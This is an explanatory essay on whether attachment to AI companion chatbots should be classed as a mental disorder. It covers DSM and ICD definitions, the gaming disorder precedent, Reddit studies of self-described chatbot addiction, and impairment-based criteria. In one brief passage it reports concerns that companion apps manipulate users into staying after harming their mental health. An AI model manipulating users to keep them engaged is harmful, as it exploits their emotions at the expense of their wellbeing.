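# When Attachment to an AI Counts as a Disorder, and What Follows for Law

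## AI attachment and the meaning of mental disorder

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for this purpose. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describe them as chatbots for personalised, emotionally engaging interaction. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also becomes a companion when someone treats it as one. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, concludes that the difference between companion products and general assistants hardly matters for policy, because the risks come from the underlying language models and from design features that both share.

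Many users form an attachment, or emotional bond, to such a chatbot. The same kind of bond that comforts one person can cause another to lose sleep, a job or friends. Clinicians have to decide whether to treat it, and courts have to decide whether a company is liable for an injury. Companies have to decide when to intervene, and legislators what to prohibit. No diagnostic manual lists a disorder of attachment to AI. Some researchers want to recognise an addiction to AI. Others would judge the attachment by the harm to a person's life, or use existing diagnoses such as depression. Another option is to regulate the product without diagnosing the user. Each of these positions relies on ideas from psychiatry about what a disorder is.

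### How many people use AI companions

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship affects people's social lives, or something else explains both.

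Around 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Given the share of the sample who used companions, at least three-quarters of those users must have had such a friendship, so the image of companion users as friendless does not fit most of them.

Figures for adults' use of chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on what is measured. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had used them for emotional support in the past year. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. These figures are compatible because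 someone who asks ChatGPT a hundred questions about work and one about a break-up can count as a user in the surveys while adding only one message to the 1.9%.

### The two manuals and the definition of a disorder

Psychiatry has two main reference works. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11), which covers all of medicine and is used to record and compare health data across countries. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a condition enters the ICD if there is sufficient evidence that it exists and the category is useful to the classification's users.

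The DSM also contains a general definition of mental disorder. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six versions that appeared between 1980 and 2022. The current version defines a mental disorder as a syndrome with a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotion regulation or behaviour. The disturbance must reflect a dysfunction in the psychological, biological or developmental processes behind mental functioning. Such disorders "usually" come with significant distress or disability. An expectable response to a common stressor or loss does not count, nor does behaviour that merely offends society. Loving a chatbot is therefore not a disorder just because most people find it strange.

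The order of these elements has changed. In 1980 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the committee behind DSM-III put distress and disability first, partly to justify the removal of homosexuality from the manual. DSM-5 put dysfunction first. Telles-Correia, Saraiva and Gonçalves (2018), in *Mental Disorder*, object that ideas about how a mind ought to function easily absorb moral and social values. A clinician who believes that human attachment is naturally meant for other humans, for example, could see a dysfunction in a man who works, sleeps, sees his friends and is happily in love with a chatbot. He would have no disorder under a definition that starts with harm, because he is neither distressed nor disabled.

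Harm alone does not make something a disorder. Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021), in *What is a mental disorder?*, give the example of racism, which does great harm but which they attribute mostly to culture and socialisation rather than individual dysfunction. They also concede that psychiatrists rarely observe dysfunction directly and, in many conditions, infer it from the severity of symptoms and the distress and impairment they cause.

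This is why so much depends on the clinical-significance criterion, which in most DSM entries requires that the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment in social, occupational or other important areas of life. It sets the threshold for disorder when symptoms such as sadness, worry or long hours at a screen blend into ordinary experience. A user who functions well but suffers badly over the bond could meet the criterion on distress alone. Clinicians must judge how much is "significant", and where the line is drawn has large consequences. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* points to several-fold differences in the prevalence of psychiatric disorders depending on whether researchers include mild cases.

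### Categories and degrees

Both manuals are mainly categorical, meaning that a person either has a given disorder or does not. In a dimensional approach, the problem is a matter of degree, like blood pressure, and people draw the line between well and ill for a purpose. Stein and colleagues describe how doctors lowered the threshold for "high" cholesterol once statins could reduce the risk, and lowered it again when cheap generic versions arrived.

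The two approaches are compatible, since a clinician can measure severity on a scale and still need a cut-off to decide whom to treat. But a category can suggest a natural boundary where none exists. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* raises this concern especially about behaviour that ranges from common and normal to harmful, as gaming does. Talking to a chatbot also spans that range.

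### Gaming disorder as the precedent

Gaming disorder is the closest thing to a test case, and both supporters and opponents of an AI diagnosis cite it. Under ICD-11 a clinician has to find all of the following:

1. Impaired control over gaming, e.g. over when and how often the person plays, for how long, and when they stop.
2. Increasing priority for gaming, to the point where it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities.
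3. Continuation or escalation of gaming despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also significantly damage an important part of the person's life, such as family, friendships, school or work, and must usually have lasted at least a year. WHO mentions only impairment for this requirement, whereas *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) lists significant distress or impairment. The paper adds that clinicians may shorten the period to six months in severe cases, that they must rule out other explanations, such as a manic episode, before making a diagnosis, and that frequent play alone is not enough for one.

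The American counterpart, Internet gaming disorder, has a weaker status. The American Psychiatric Association lists it in DSM-5-TR among conditions that need further research, such as caffeine use disorder. The proposed criteria require five of nine symptoms over 12 months and significant distress or impairment. The nine include withdrawal, tolerance (needing more and more play for the same effect), deceiving others about the amount of play, and gaming to escape a bad mood. None of these four is a criterion in ICD-11. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* points out that two patients with the diagnosis may have few symptoms in common. They may share only one, since each needs just five of the nine. Escape is also a poor marker, because gamers without the disorder report it too. The same objection would apply to an escape criterion for chatbot use,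 since people without a disorder may also talk to a chatbot after a hard day.

WHO took several years to reach its decision. The DSM-5 proposal appeared in 2013. WHO began annual meetings in 2014, which eventually involved 66 experts from 25 countries, and put gaming disorder into a draft of ICD-11 in 2015. The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 in May 2019, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2022, according to the journalist Sinead Donnelly. Much of the pressure came from clinics. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019) describes a Japanese addiction centre where gaming was the main problem for 241 of 269 internet-addiction patients, many of whom had dropped out of school or lost a job.

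The games industry opposed the decision. The Entertainment Software Association, an American trade body, insisted that video games are not addictive. The industry had an interest in the outcome, but some academics, many of them media psychologists, also thought the evidence too weak and feared overdiagnosis, stigma and moral panic. Opinion remained divided after the vote. Psychiatric Times reported a 2020 survey of 214 scholars in which 56.5% supported WHO's diagnosis and 49.7% agreed with the DSM-5 criteria.

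Later research has not settled the matter. Musetti and colleagues cite brain studies that found similarities with gambling and substance-use disorders, but also a follow-up study in which 60.4% of diagnosed participants had a different diagnostic status a year later. The researchers thought the many mild cases in their sample might partly explain this. Even so, that is a high rate of change for a condition that clinicians should normally diagnose only after 12 months.

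The gaming precedent shows that a behaviour involving no drug can enter an official classification while experts still disagree about it. WHO's decision came well over thirty years after the first clinical reports of harmful over-involvement in video games, and ChatGPT has only been available since 2022.

### Attachment, dependence, problematic use and addiction

Neither DSM-5-TR nor ICD-11 lists an AI-related disorder, as Vasiliu (2026) confirms in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review from late May 2026. Researchers have proposed criteria for an AI addiction and published rates of "dependence", but they use these words in different ways, so both need defining.

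Attachment is the bond itself, which may be harmless, helpful or harmful. Emotional dependence is a felt need to use the chatbot to manage one's emotions, and it can exist without damaging the person's life. Problematic use involves distress or functional impairment, but the term does not imply that a distinct disorder is the cause. Addiction is the strongest term and implies lost control over the activity and persistence despite harm. Gambling is the only behavioural addiction that DSM-5-TR fully recognises; ICD-11 also recognises gaming.

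Vasiliu arranges three of these terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. The pyramid ranks dependence as more severe than problematic use, but by the review's own definitions, problematic use involves impairment or distress, while dependence may occur without clear impairment. A widow who feels that she needs her nightly conversation with a chatbot, but is otherwise well, would then be a more severe case than a student who lost his degree because of his chatbot use. It seems better to assess need and harm separately.

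Vasiliu recounts a case that shows why the choice of term matters. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression spent about two hours a day using ChatGPT to role-play with five virtual lovers, all modelled on one idol. His sleep and work suffered, and he reported rumination and considerable stress. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two caring sister figures and dropped all romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. This was clearly problematic use. The evidence for addiction is much weaker, because he could change the pattern so quickly and kept using the chatbot afterwards. The role-play may also have been part of his depression, which is already a recognised diagnosis.

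Withdrawal is hard to interpret for a different reason. When Replika removed its erotic role-play function, users described grief, anger and a sense of loss. Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal, but they also resemble what people feel when a relationship ends. Under the DSM definition, an expectable response to a common loss is not a mental disorder. It is unclear whether losing a chatbot partner counts as a common loss, a question that did not arise with gaming.

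### What a diagnosis changes in practice

A diagnosis affects treatment first. According to Humphreys, the lack of an agreed definition before ICD-11 made it harder for clinicians to develop treatment for gaming patients and for governments to monitor the problem. Even so, Japan's first programme for internet addiction opened in 2011, and by 2019 there were 84. *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder* names the training of health professionals as a key challenge that remained after WHO's decision to include the disorder.

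A diagnosis can also affect payment, because health insurers commonly expect a diagnostic code before they pay for treatment. The American Psychiatric Association (2024) publishes coding updates together with changes to the criteria. Without a code for AI attachment, a clinician has to bill for another condition the patient has, such as depression or an anxiety disorder, and some patients will have none.

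A common definition helps researchers compare results. Supporters of the gaming diagnosis expected it to stimulate work on prevalence, treatment and prevention, and *Moral panic and gaming disorder* describes a number of studies that followed. But a definition adopted too early can commit researchers to collecting data in its terms before anyone knows whether those terms are right.

In court, a recognised diagnosis gives an expert witness published criteria to apply, but it does not establish who or what caused the condition. The American Psychiatric Association counts forensic and legal specialists among the users of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR. But in the manual's cautionary statement, it describes DSM-5-TR as a classification for clinical, educational and research settings and warns against mechanical use by people without clinical training. Fear of legal misuse can keep a condition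 out of the manual. Stein and colleagues report that such misuse was a major concern about "paraphilic coercive disorder", a proposed diagnosis that could have helped to excuse rapists or to detain people indefinitely.

Finally, legislators can write a law without relying on a diagnosis, and many have. By the end of July 2026, JCOTS counted 16 American states with chatbot legislation, most of it directed at risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. The commission's term, "emotional and relational harms", covers negative effects on people's psychological states, emotional conditions and social lives, which is far broader than any psychiatric category. A statute tied to a diagnosis would be narrower and probably easier to apply consistently, but it would also adopt the diagnostic threshold. If the criteria were like those for gaming disorder, the statute would normally not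 cover a teenager who reached a crisis after six weeks with a chatbot.

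## The case for an addiction diagnosis

Supporters of an addiction diagnosis start with users who want to stop and cannot. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote a Reddit user who kept deleting and reinstalling a chatbot app. The user said that only the chats still excited them and that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Supporters see this loss of control as the core of the problem, and the term "problematic use" would cover only the harm.

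Supporters of a diagnosis also expect practical benefits. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for addictive chatbot use, and a shared definition would let researchers recruit comparable patients to test one. Some clinics already offer help. The British rehab provider UKAT invites readers of *What Is AI Addiction?* to call if their relationship with AI feels unmanageable, and the American treatment centre Windmill Wellness Ranch makes a similar offer in *AI Addiction*. Both businesses gain from the label, but a diagnosis would also give their customers agreed criteria for judging whether they need treatment, which they now lack.

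Naming the problem can also warn the public. In the University of British Columbia news article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen's senior co-author Dongwook Yoon argues that people can protect themselves better once they know what contributes to the harm. He complains that some researchers deny the problem is real. Some clinicians already speak of addiction. Riam, Baabouchi and colleagues, child psychiatrists at a Moroccan hospital, do so in *Adolescent Addiction to Conversational AI* (2025). *Assessing and Treating Digital Behavioral Addictions* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), which reports on a talk at the American Psychiatric Association's meeting, lists reliance on AI beside gaming and gambling. Supporters can also cite gaming disorder as a precedent for official recognition.

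In *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) think that addiction to chatbots may deserve separate recognition, rather than being added to an existing category such as problematic internet use. They argue that a chatbot may satisfy social and emotional needs more powerfully than earlier internet applications did, because it is available at any hour, adapts to its user and converses like a person.

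### The six components of addiction

Most research on AI addiction relies on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's components model, which has six components. According to Isbulan and colleagues, the model began with gambling, and researchers later extended it to internet use, gaming and social networks. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) sorts teenagers' posts about the companion app Character.AI under the same components, and the examples below come from those posts.

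- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour. One teenager thought all day about a character they regarded as their girlfriend.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses the activity to change how they feel. One asked bots for comfort and to hear that the bots believed in them.
- **Tolerance:** the person needs more and more of the activity for the same effect. One began by using the app occasionally and came to use it every day while sinking into depression.
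- **Withdrawal:** stopping brings unpleasant feelings. One deleted the app but still thought about the characters daily and felt guilty for abandoning them.
- **Conflict:** the activity interferes with the rest of the person's life or with their own wishes. One skipped classes to chat.
- **Relapse:** the person tries to stop and returns. A 15-year-old kept reinstalling the app shortly after quitting.

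### What self-described addicts report

Shen and colleagues looked for these components in accounts by adults and teenagers who believed they had a problem. They searched Reddit for posts with words such as "chatbot" and "addiction", chose 14 forums, and collected 794 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. Three coders developed categories on a first batch of 50 entries and then coded a second batch independently. Their agreement was .69 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed mostly over people who discussed AI addiction in general without saying they had experienced it, so the team restricted the study to people who called themselves addicted or feared they might be. Agreement on a third batch rose to .78, and the coders then divided up the remaining entries. In the end, 334 entries qualified.

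The researchers attribute the attraction to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. They distinguish three types of addiction, and the strategies people found helpful varied by type.

| Type | Entries | Pattern of use | Common background | What people said about recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Immersion in invented worlds and characters, often in preference to real life | Maladaptive daydreaming, i.e. fantasy so excessive that it disrupts daily life | Hobbies and substitutes such as writing, drawing or roleplay without AI helped in 18 of 19 entries; seeking real connections failed in all 3 |
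| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Attachment to a chatbot as a friend, partner or relative | Loneliness | Seeking real connections helped in all 4 |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Compulsive, open-ended questioning | None identified | No strategy stood out |

Cutting down or stopping was the most common strategy across all types, described as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Supporters of a diagnosis can use these results to argue that it would improve treatment, since advice to make friends seems to suit one group and not another. But this comparison rests on seven entries, and the people in them judged their own recovery.

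The types also make a single diagnosis harder to defend. Only the companion type is mainly about attachment, and it makes up about a quarter of the entries. A diagnosis of "AI addiction" would put a lonely man in love with a chatbot in the same category as a student who cannot stop asking ChatGPT questions. If the man recovers by making friends, loneliness may have been the problem to treat. He could still have been addicted, since people also give up drinking when their lives improve, but it would be unclear what the diagnosis added.

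Of the 334 entries, 197 described symptoms. Salience appeared in 109 of these, conflict in 63, relapse in 45, withdrawal in 38 and mood modification in 28. Shen and colleagues offer these symptoms as a reply to papers such as *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025), which question whether chatbot use causes the impairment an addiction requires. The 63 accounts of conflict are evidence that some users neglect other parts of their lives. But 137 of the 334 entries described no symptoms, perhaps because some users left them out of a short comment and others used "addicted" loosely, as people do about a television series.

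The study cannot show how common AI addiction is, because the researchers searched for people who used the word "addiction" or a similar one. People who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post about quitting. The search also makes the match with Griffiths's model weaker evidence than it seems. When choosing forums and keywords, the researchers treated a post as relevant if it fitted definitions of behavioural addiction, for which they cite Griffiths. They then used his components to code the symptoms, so some agreement between the posts and the model was inevitable.

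### Teenagers on Character.AI

Namvarpour and colleagues studied a younger group on a single forum. They collected posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained terms such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", and used a language model to pick out those by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. After a manual check, 318 posts from 291 accounts remained. The researchers prefer the word "overreliance" and avoid calling the teenagers addicts, although many of the teenagers called themselves addicts.

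One teenager reported spending 89 hours on a screen in a week, and others described lost sleep, skipped meals and falling grades. In 60 posts (18.9%), the writers were frustrated that they could not control their use, and in 40 (12.6%) they put Character.AI ahead of everything else. These findings are the best support for an addiction diagnosis because they show both a wish to stop and visible damage.

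Other components were rare, even in Reddit posts that the researchers had selected for the language of addiction. Only 15 posts (4.7%) described a relapse, and five (1.6%) described a growing need for the app. The teenagers were writing about whatever troubled them and nobody asked them about each symptom, so the true figures could be higher. Clinical interviews would settle this.

Many of the teenagers had turned to the app because they were already struggling. The most common reason was to cope with stress or distress, which 39 posts mentioned, and another 24 mentioned loneliness or isolation. Some stopped without treatment. In 18 posts, use fell after the writer made friends, began a relationship or became busy with other things, and in 17 the writer lost interest because new content filters had made the bots dull. For these teenagers, the chatbot seems to have been a substitute they could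 give up. The 15 who relapsed are closer to what supporters of a diagnosis have in mind.

### The role a companion plays

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew on posts from seven Reddit communities about chatbots and AI companions rather than selecting posts about addiction, which avoids part of the selection problem. A language model extracted 8,207 exchanges between users and companions from the 248,830 posts. The researchers grouped these exchanges by the companion's role, such as friend, romantic partner, coach or guardian. The model also looked for signs of addiction based on Griffiths's components.

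Salience was most common with soulmates and romantic partners, at 32% and 29% of exchanges, but disruption of daily life was more common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%) than with either. If this pattern holds up, a diagnosis or safety rule that covered only romantic chatbots would miss many of the people whose lives suffer. Another possible explanation is that people look for a coach when their lives are already in disorder. The study did not follow users over time, so it does not show whether the disruption began before or after they started using the chatbot.

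The measure of addiction is also very broad. One user sent a picture of a burrito to an AI companion and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count this as two signs of addiction, mood modification and salience, though the same exchange with a human would pass for flirting. They also replace tolerance with "attachment to chatbot", which makes the bond itself a symptom, so anyone who is fond of a companion shows one sign of addiction. Human annotators checked a sample and found the model's labels for addiction signs 80% accurate, but that only shows that the model applied the definitions fairly well.

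### Tolerance and withdrawal

The comparison with drugs is weakest for tolerance and withdrawal, because both can describe any relationship a person values. People who fall in love want to see more of each other and are miserable when they part.

Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more time for the same effect. They suggest that chatbot users show it in other ways, by opening more conversations at once, using the chatbot for more kinds of tasks or turning to it for new kinds of support. They cite earlier research in which gamers also rarely described needing more time and talked instead about pursuing new rewards. This may be right, but people also find more uses for any good tool, and friends come to rely on each other for more things. The teenager whose use grew with their depression is not a clearer example, because the depression could explain the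 increase.

The evidence for withdrawal has a similar problem. In the largest group of posts that Namvarpour and colleagues classified as withdrawal, 22 in all, teenagers were upset about changes to Character.AI, including the deletion of characters they loved. One could not sleep for fear that a chatbot lover would be gone by morning. Only five posts described lingering thoughts about the app or its characters after quitting. Teenagers upset by changes to the app may need help, but their distress, like the reaction of Replika's users, resembles grief more than craving.

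Supporters can reasonably answer that a diagnosis needs neither component, since WHO's criteria for gaming disorder require neither. A diagnosis of AI addiction built the same way would rest on relapse, salience and conflict, which are harder to explain as ordinary affection. People in love may think about each other all day, but they do not usually keep trying and failing to stop.

### The proposed diagnoses

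Few published proposals have taken this route. An early one was "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder", which Garcia, in *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency*, describes as excessive dependence on ChatGPT for social interaction, decisions and emotional support. The best-known name is probably "generative AI addiction syndrome", from a 2025 paper by Kooli, Kooli and Kooli in the *Asian Journal of Psychiatry*. It covers all generative AI, not only companions. The paper's subtitle, "A new behavioral disorder?", presents the proposal as a question. Even so, Windmill Wellness Ranch cites the paper on its page for prospective patients, and Counseling Wellness Pgh's *ChatGPT Addiction* includes the condition among "potential psychological diagnoses". A tentative name can thus reach the public well before psychiatrists agree on who has the condition.

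Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *The evolution and reconstruction of digital addiction* and set out benchmarks for what they call "intelligent symbiotic digital addiction". Its emotional form, "algorithmic intimacy disorder", involves a lasting preference for AI over human relationships that leads to substantial isolation, together with marked distress when the companion is unavailable. Its cognitive form, "generative dependency syndrome", involves a decline in the ability to reason without AI. They would diagnose either form only if the problems significantly disrupt the person's life, so heavy use alone would not count.

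That last condition is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the diagnosis depend mostly on impairment. None of the benchmarks requires failed attempts to stop or any other loss of control over use. A recluse who is content with a chatbot, has never tried to give it up and panics during an outage could qualify as an addict. The proposal comes from a review of other people's research, and the review did not test the benchmarks on patients.

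### The supporters' reply

Supporters can concede much of this and still have a case. Shen and colleagues chose Reddit because they regard cases as relatively rare, and forums are a good place to find varied accounts of a rare problem. Such a study only has to show that some people have the condition, not how many. Doctors often describe a new condition from a handful of striking cases before anyone measures how common it is. Shen and colleagues also note that experts still dispute gaming disorder but accept that the harm deserves investigation, and warn that refusing to recognise a real problem hurts users too.

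This is a strong argument for taking the sufferers seriously and doing more research, but it does not show that they have a distinct disorder. To show that, clinicians would have to interview people who did not enter the sample by calling themselves addicted, and check whether the loss of control remains after accounting for depression, loneliness and other compulsive internet use. Shen and colleagues recommend follow-up studies with experts.

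Surveys outside Reddit suggest that such a study would need careful criteria. Vasiliu describes a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe who used AI largely for coursework. Of these students, 65.8% reported failed attempts to cut down, but the researchers found addictive patterns in only 32.7%. Failed attempts to stop are the most persuasive symptom in the Reddit accounts, but in this group they were twice as common as the addictive patterns they are supposed to indicate.

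## The case for judging by functional impairment

If failed attempts to stop are as common as the Zimbabwean survey suggests, clinicians cannot use them to judge how badly someone is doing. Another approach is to look at how the attachment affects the person's life, and to give no weight to the strength of the bond or the number of hours in themselves. Under this approach, a man who has lost his job because he talks to a chatbot all day needs help, even if he is barely fond of it and whatever his condition is called. A woman who adores her chatbot and lives well needs no treatment.

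Research on other habits also supports judging by impairment. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, a 2026 paper, cites warnings that the frequency or amount of an activity is not enough to make it an addiction. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* describes a definition of behavioural addiction that requires serious impairment or distress. The definition excludes activities that take time from the rest of life without harming it, and any activity that is a way of coping, even a bad one. The coping exclusion would rule out many people who turn to a chatbot for comfort, including some who are severely impaired, though their use could still count as problematic.

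### Vasiliu's four features

Vasiliu, a psychiatrist in Bucharest, comes close to this position. Besides his ranking of problematic use, dependence and addiction, he suggests four features of problematic use as a guide for clinicians and researchers:

1. **Loss of control:** the person has tried to cut down or regulate their use and failed.
2. **Functional impairment:** study, work or social life has suffered.
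3. **Emotional reliance:** the person uses the chatbot to regulate their mood or cope with distress.
4. **Persistence:** the person continues despite knowing about the negative consequences.

He calls the framework tentative and proposes no new disorder. He thinks that in many cases the use may be a secondary way of coping rather than an addiction in its own right.

Three of the features resemble WHO's criteria for gaming disorder. The fourth, emotional reliance, is the weakest, because people rely on spouses, friends and dogs in the same way. Vasiliu also requires only "several" of the features, without saying how many or whether impairment must be among them. Someone who finds comfort in a chatbot and has twice failed to cut down has two features but may still function well. But since his definition of problematic use already involves harm, it makes sense to treat harm as the deciding feature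 and the other three as clues to how it arose.

### Strong attachment in people who function well

There would be little reason to assess attachment and impairment separately if attachment usually damaged people's lives. Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, thinks the bond can be real and strong without being a problem. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), he applies the four markers psychologists use to recognise attachment between people. Users seek closeness to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and gain confidence from it to get on with their lives. The evidence for the fourth is the most tentative, but it includes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those who did not.

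In a study De Freitas co-wrote, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than that of a pet. Yet in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas said that emotional attachment "per se, is not problematic". He worried about what can follow from it, including "dysfunctional emotional dependence", in which people keep using an app after it has harmed their mental health, for example by manipulating them into staying. This definition requires harm, but not necessarily to the person's job or friendships.

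The most committed users are probably those on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. Some wear wedding rings for their chatbots. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025. The model classified 25.4% of them as showing a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as showing net harm. It identified emotional dependency in 9.5%, avoidance of real relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%.

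One member with borderline personality disorder found people exhausting because every glance seemed to hide a judgement. Talking to a chatbot called Solin was restful and left the member with more energy for human friends. The member was clearly attached to Solin but could "technically live without him". Another member wrote "I need him" about a chatbot that had helped more than any therapist, and did not consider the relationship unhealthy. This member was emotionally dependent by their own account, but the post showed no sign that the dependence had damaged their life.

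These figures do not show how many members function well. The researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, and an account of a ruined marriage is unlikely to rank high in a supportive forum. People whom a chatbot harmed badly may also have left. The model found no negative effects in 71.0% of the posts, but someone who posts a picture of a chatbot boyfriend has no reason to mention a warning from their boss. The model's classifications also agreed only moderately with those of a second language model. The researchers had no demographic data, and they acknowledge selection bias. The study supports the modest claim that some people have an intense bond with a chatbot and consider their lives better for it.

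The Taipei Times (2025) interviewed Peacock, a software engineer and chatbot user who described the past year as one of the most productive of their life. Peacock had taken on full-time clients, made friends and begun a healthy long-term relationship with a person. It is impossible to say whether the chatbot contributed to these changes, but it evidently did not prevent them.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Among several behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, it found relational harm most often, 27 times, alongside treating the AI as a genuine companion. The most common harm was negative emotion, and some users were upset when the companion failed to show the care or understanding they expected. People get upset with their friends for the same reason. This may be a reason to improve the product or expect less of it, but being upset is not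 the same as being unable to work or look after oneself.

### The man with five virtual lovers

The case of a 50-year-old man with five virtual lovers shows how the criterion works in a clinic. Lin and Chien described his case in "ChatGPT Addiction" (2024), and Vasiliu retells it. The man, who had no earlier addictive tendencies, gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of his idol and kept inventing new details until he had five versions of her. Lin and Chien called this a dual parasocial interaction, meaning that he had a one-sided bond with the real woman and a second bond with imitations of her that answered him.

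He spent two hours a day with the chatbot, less than many people spend watching television. He needed help because of the stress and the damage to his sleep and work, and the treatment addressed the romance but let him keep using the chatbot. A clinician who judged by hours might have set a time limit without addressing the infatuation. If the clinician had treated the attachment itself as the illness, the sister figures that replaced the lovers would also have been objectionable.

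The case shows that a psychiatrist can identify harm and act on it without first deciding whether the patient is an addict. One patient's improvement proves little about treatment, especially since his mood might have lifted anyway.

### Three users, four rules

Three invented users make the differences between the possible rules easier to see.

User A spends four hours every night with an AI companion, looks forward to it all day and finds it relaxing. But User A sleeps enough, does well at work and sees friends at weekends.

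User B spends only 40 minutes a day with an AI, but has dropped several friends, missed work to continue emotional conversations, and tried three times to stop. B is irritated by this rather than unhappy.

User C is housebound by illness, has few relationships to lose, and talks to an AI companion for three hours a day because it lifts C's mood. When the company replaces the underlying model, the companion's personality changes and C is desolate for weeks.

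A time rule needs a limit. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), by the psychiatrist Frances and the writer Noorily, mentions a two-hour daily limit that Character.AI set for users under 18 while phasing out their access. The second rule in the table uses the components model and counts anyone with at least two of its six components.

| Rule | User A | User B | User C |
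|---|---|---|---|
| More than two hours a day | Yes | No | Yes |
| At least two addiction components | Yes (salience, mood modification) | Yes (conflict, relapse) | Yes (mood modification, withdrawal) |
| Functional impairment | No | Yes | None visible |
| Marked distress | No | No | Yes, after the update |

Judging by time and judging by impairment give opposite answers for all three. The time rule flags A, who is fine, and misses B, who is badly impaired at 40 minutes a day. The hours might still matter as a warning, because someone who spends 28 hours a week on anything has less time for sleep and friends, but a clinician can ask about those directly.

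The components rule does not separate the three. Raising the threshold to all six components would not help, because none of the three would then qualify. It would be better to drop the weak components. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, a 2025 study of two questionnaires, argues against two of them. If the same holds for chatbots, A is left with only mood modification, and so is C if C's reaction to the update is grief rather than withdrawal. Only B would still have two components, and one of them, conflict, is largely the same thing as impairment.

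C is the difficult case for the impairment rule. Someone who is desolate for weeks may need help even if they have no job or friends to neglect. Under the clinical-significance criterion, distress can qualify in place of impairment, so B and C qualify for help and A does not, which seems right. It would be odd, though, to conclude that C had been ill all along, since C was content the day before the company's update changed the companion. A clinician can help C through the loss without treating the earlier bond as a disorder.

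### Problems with the criterion

The most practical objection is that impairment appears too late. B had to lose friends and miss work before the rule applied, and a teenager could fail a school year before anyone noticed.

Supporters can answer that a problem can deserve attention before it meets the threshold for treatment. Doctors measure cholesterol before anyone has a heart attack, and a parent can ask about lost sleep or failed attempts to stop long before there is a crisis. Acting on early signs alone would also risk labelling many people who would have recovered by themselves. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review from August 2026, cites a five-year study of several behavioural addictions in which excessive involvement was often temporary, and chatbot use may follow the same course. The review also notes a lack of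 rigorous studies that follow people's impairment over time, so nobody knows which early signs are reliable.

This answer does not cover suicidal thoughts, which a person can have while still going to work. Clinicians treat such thoughts as urgent in their own right, and a rule about impairment should not delay care.

A second problem is that impairment is hard to see in people who are already isolated or ill. A clinician who looks for lost friends and missed shifts will find nothing in someone who had no friends or job to begin with, yet C could be losing something less visible. Psychiatric Times lists relief from loneliness among the benefits of companions for homebound people, but adds that early evidence suggests substituting a companion for human contact may make it harder to return to human relationships. The fair comparison is with the life C would probably lead without the companion.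 If C has stopped answering a sister's weekly call, or skips physiotherapy to keep chatting, that is impairment, even if it looks small beside B's. Depression also keeps people at home, so the clinician has to work out whether the depression or the attachment came first.

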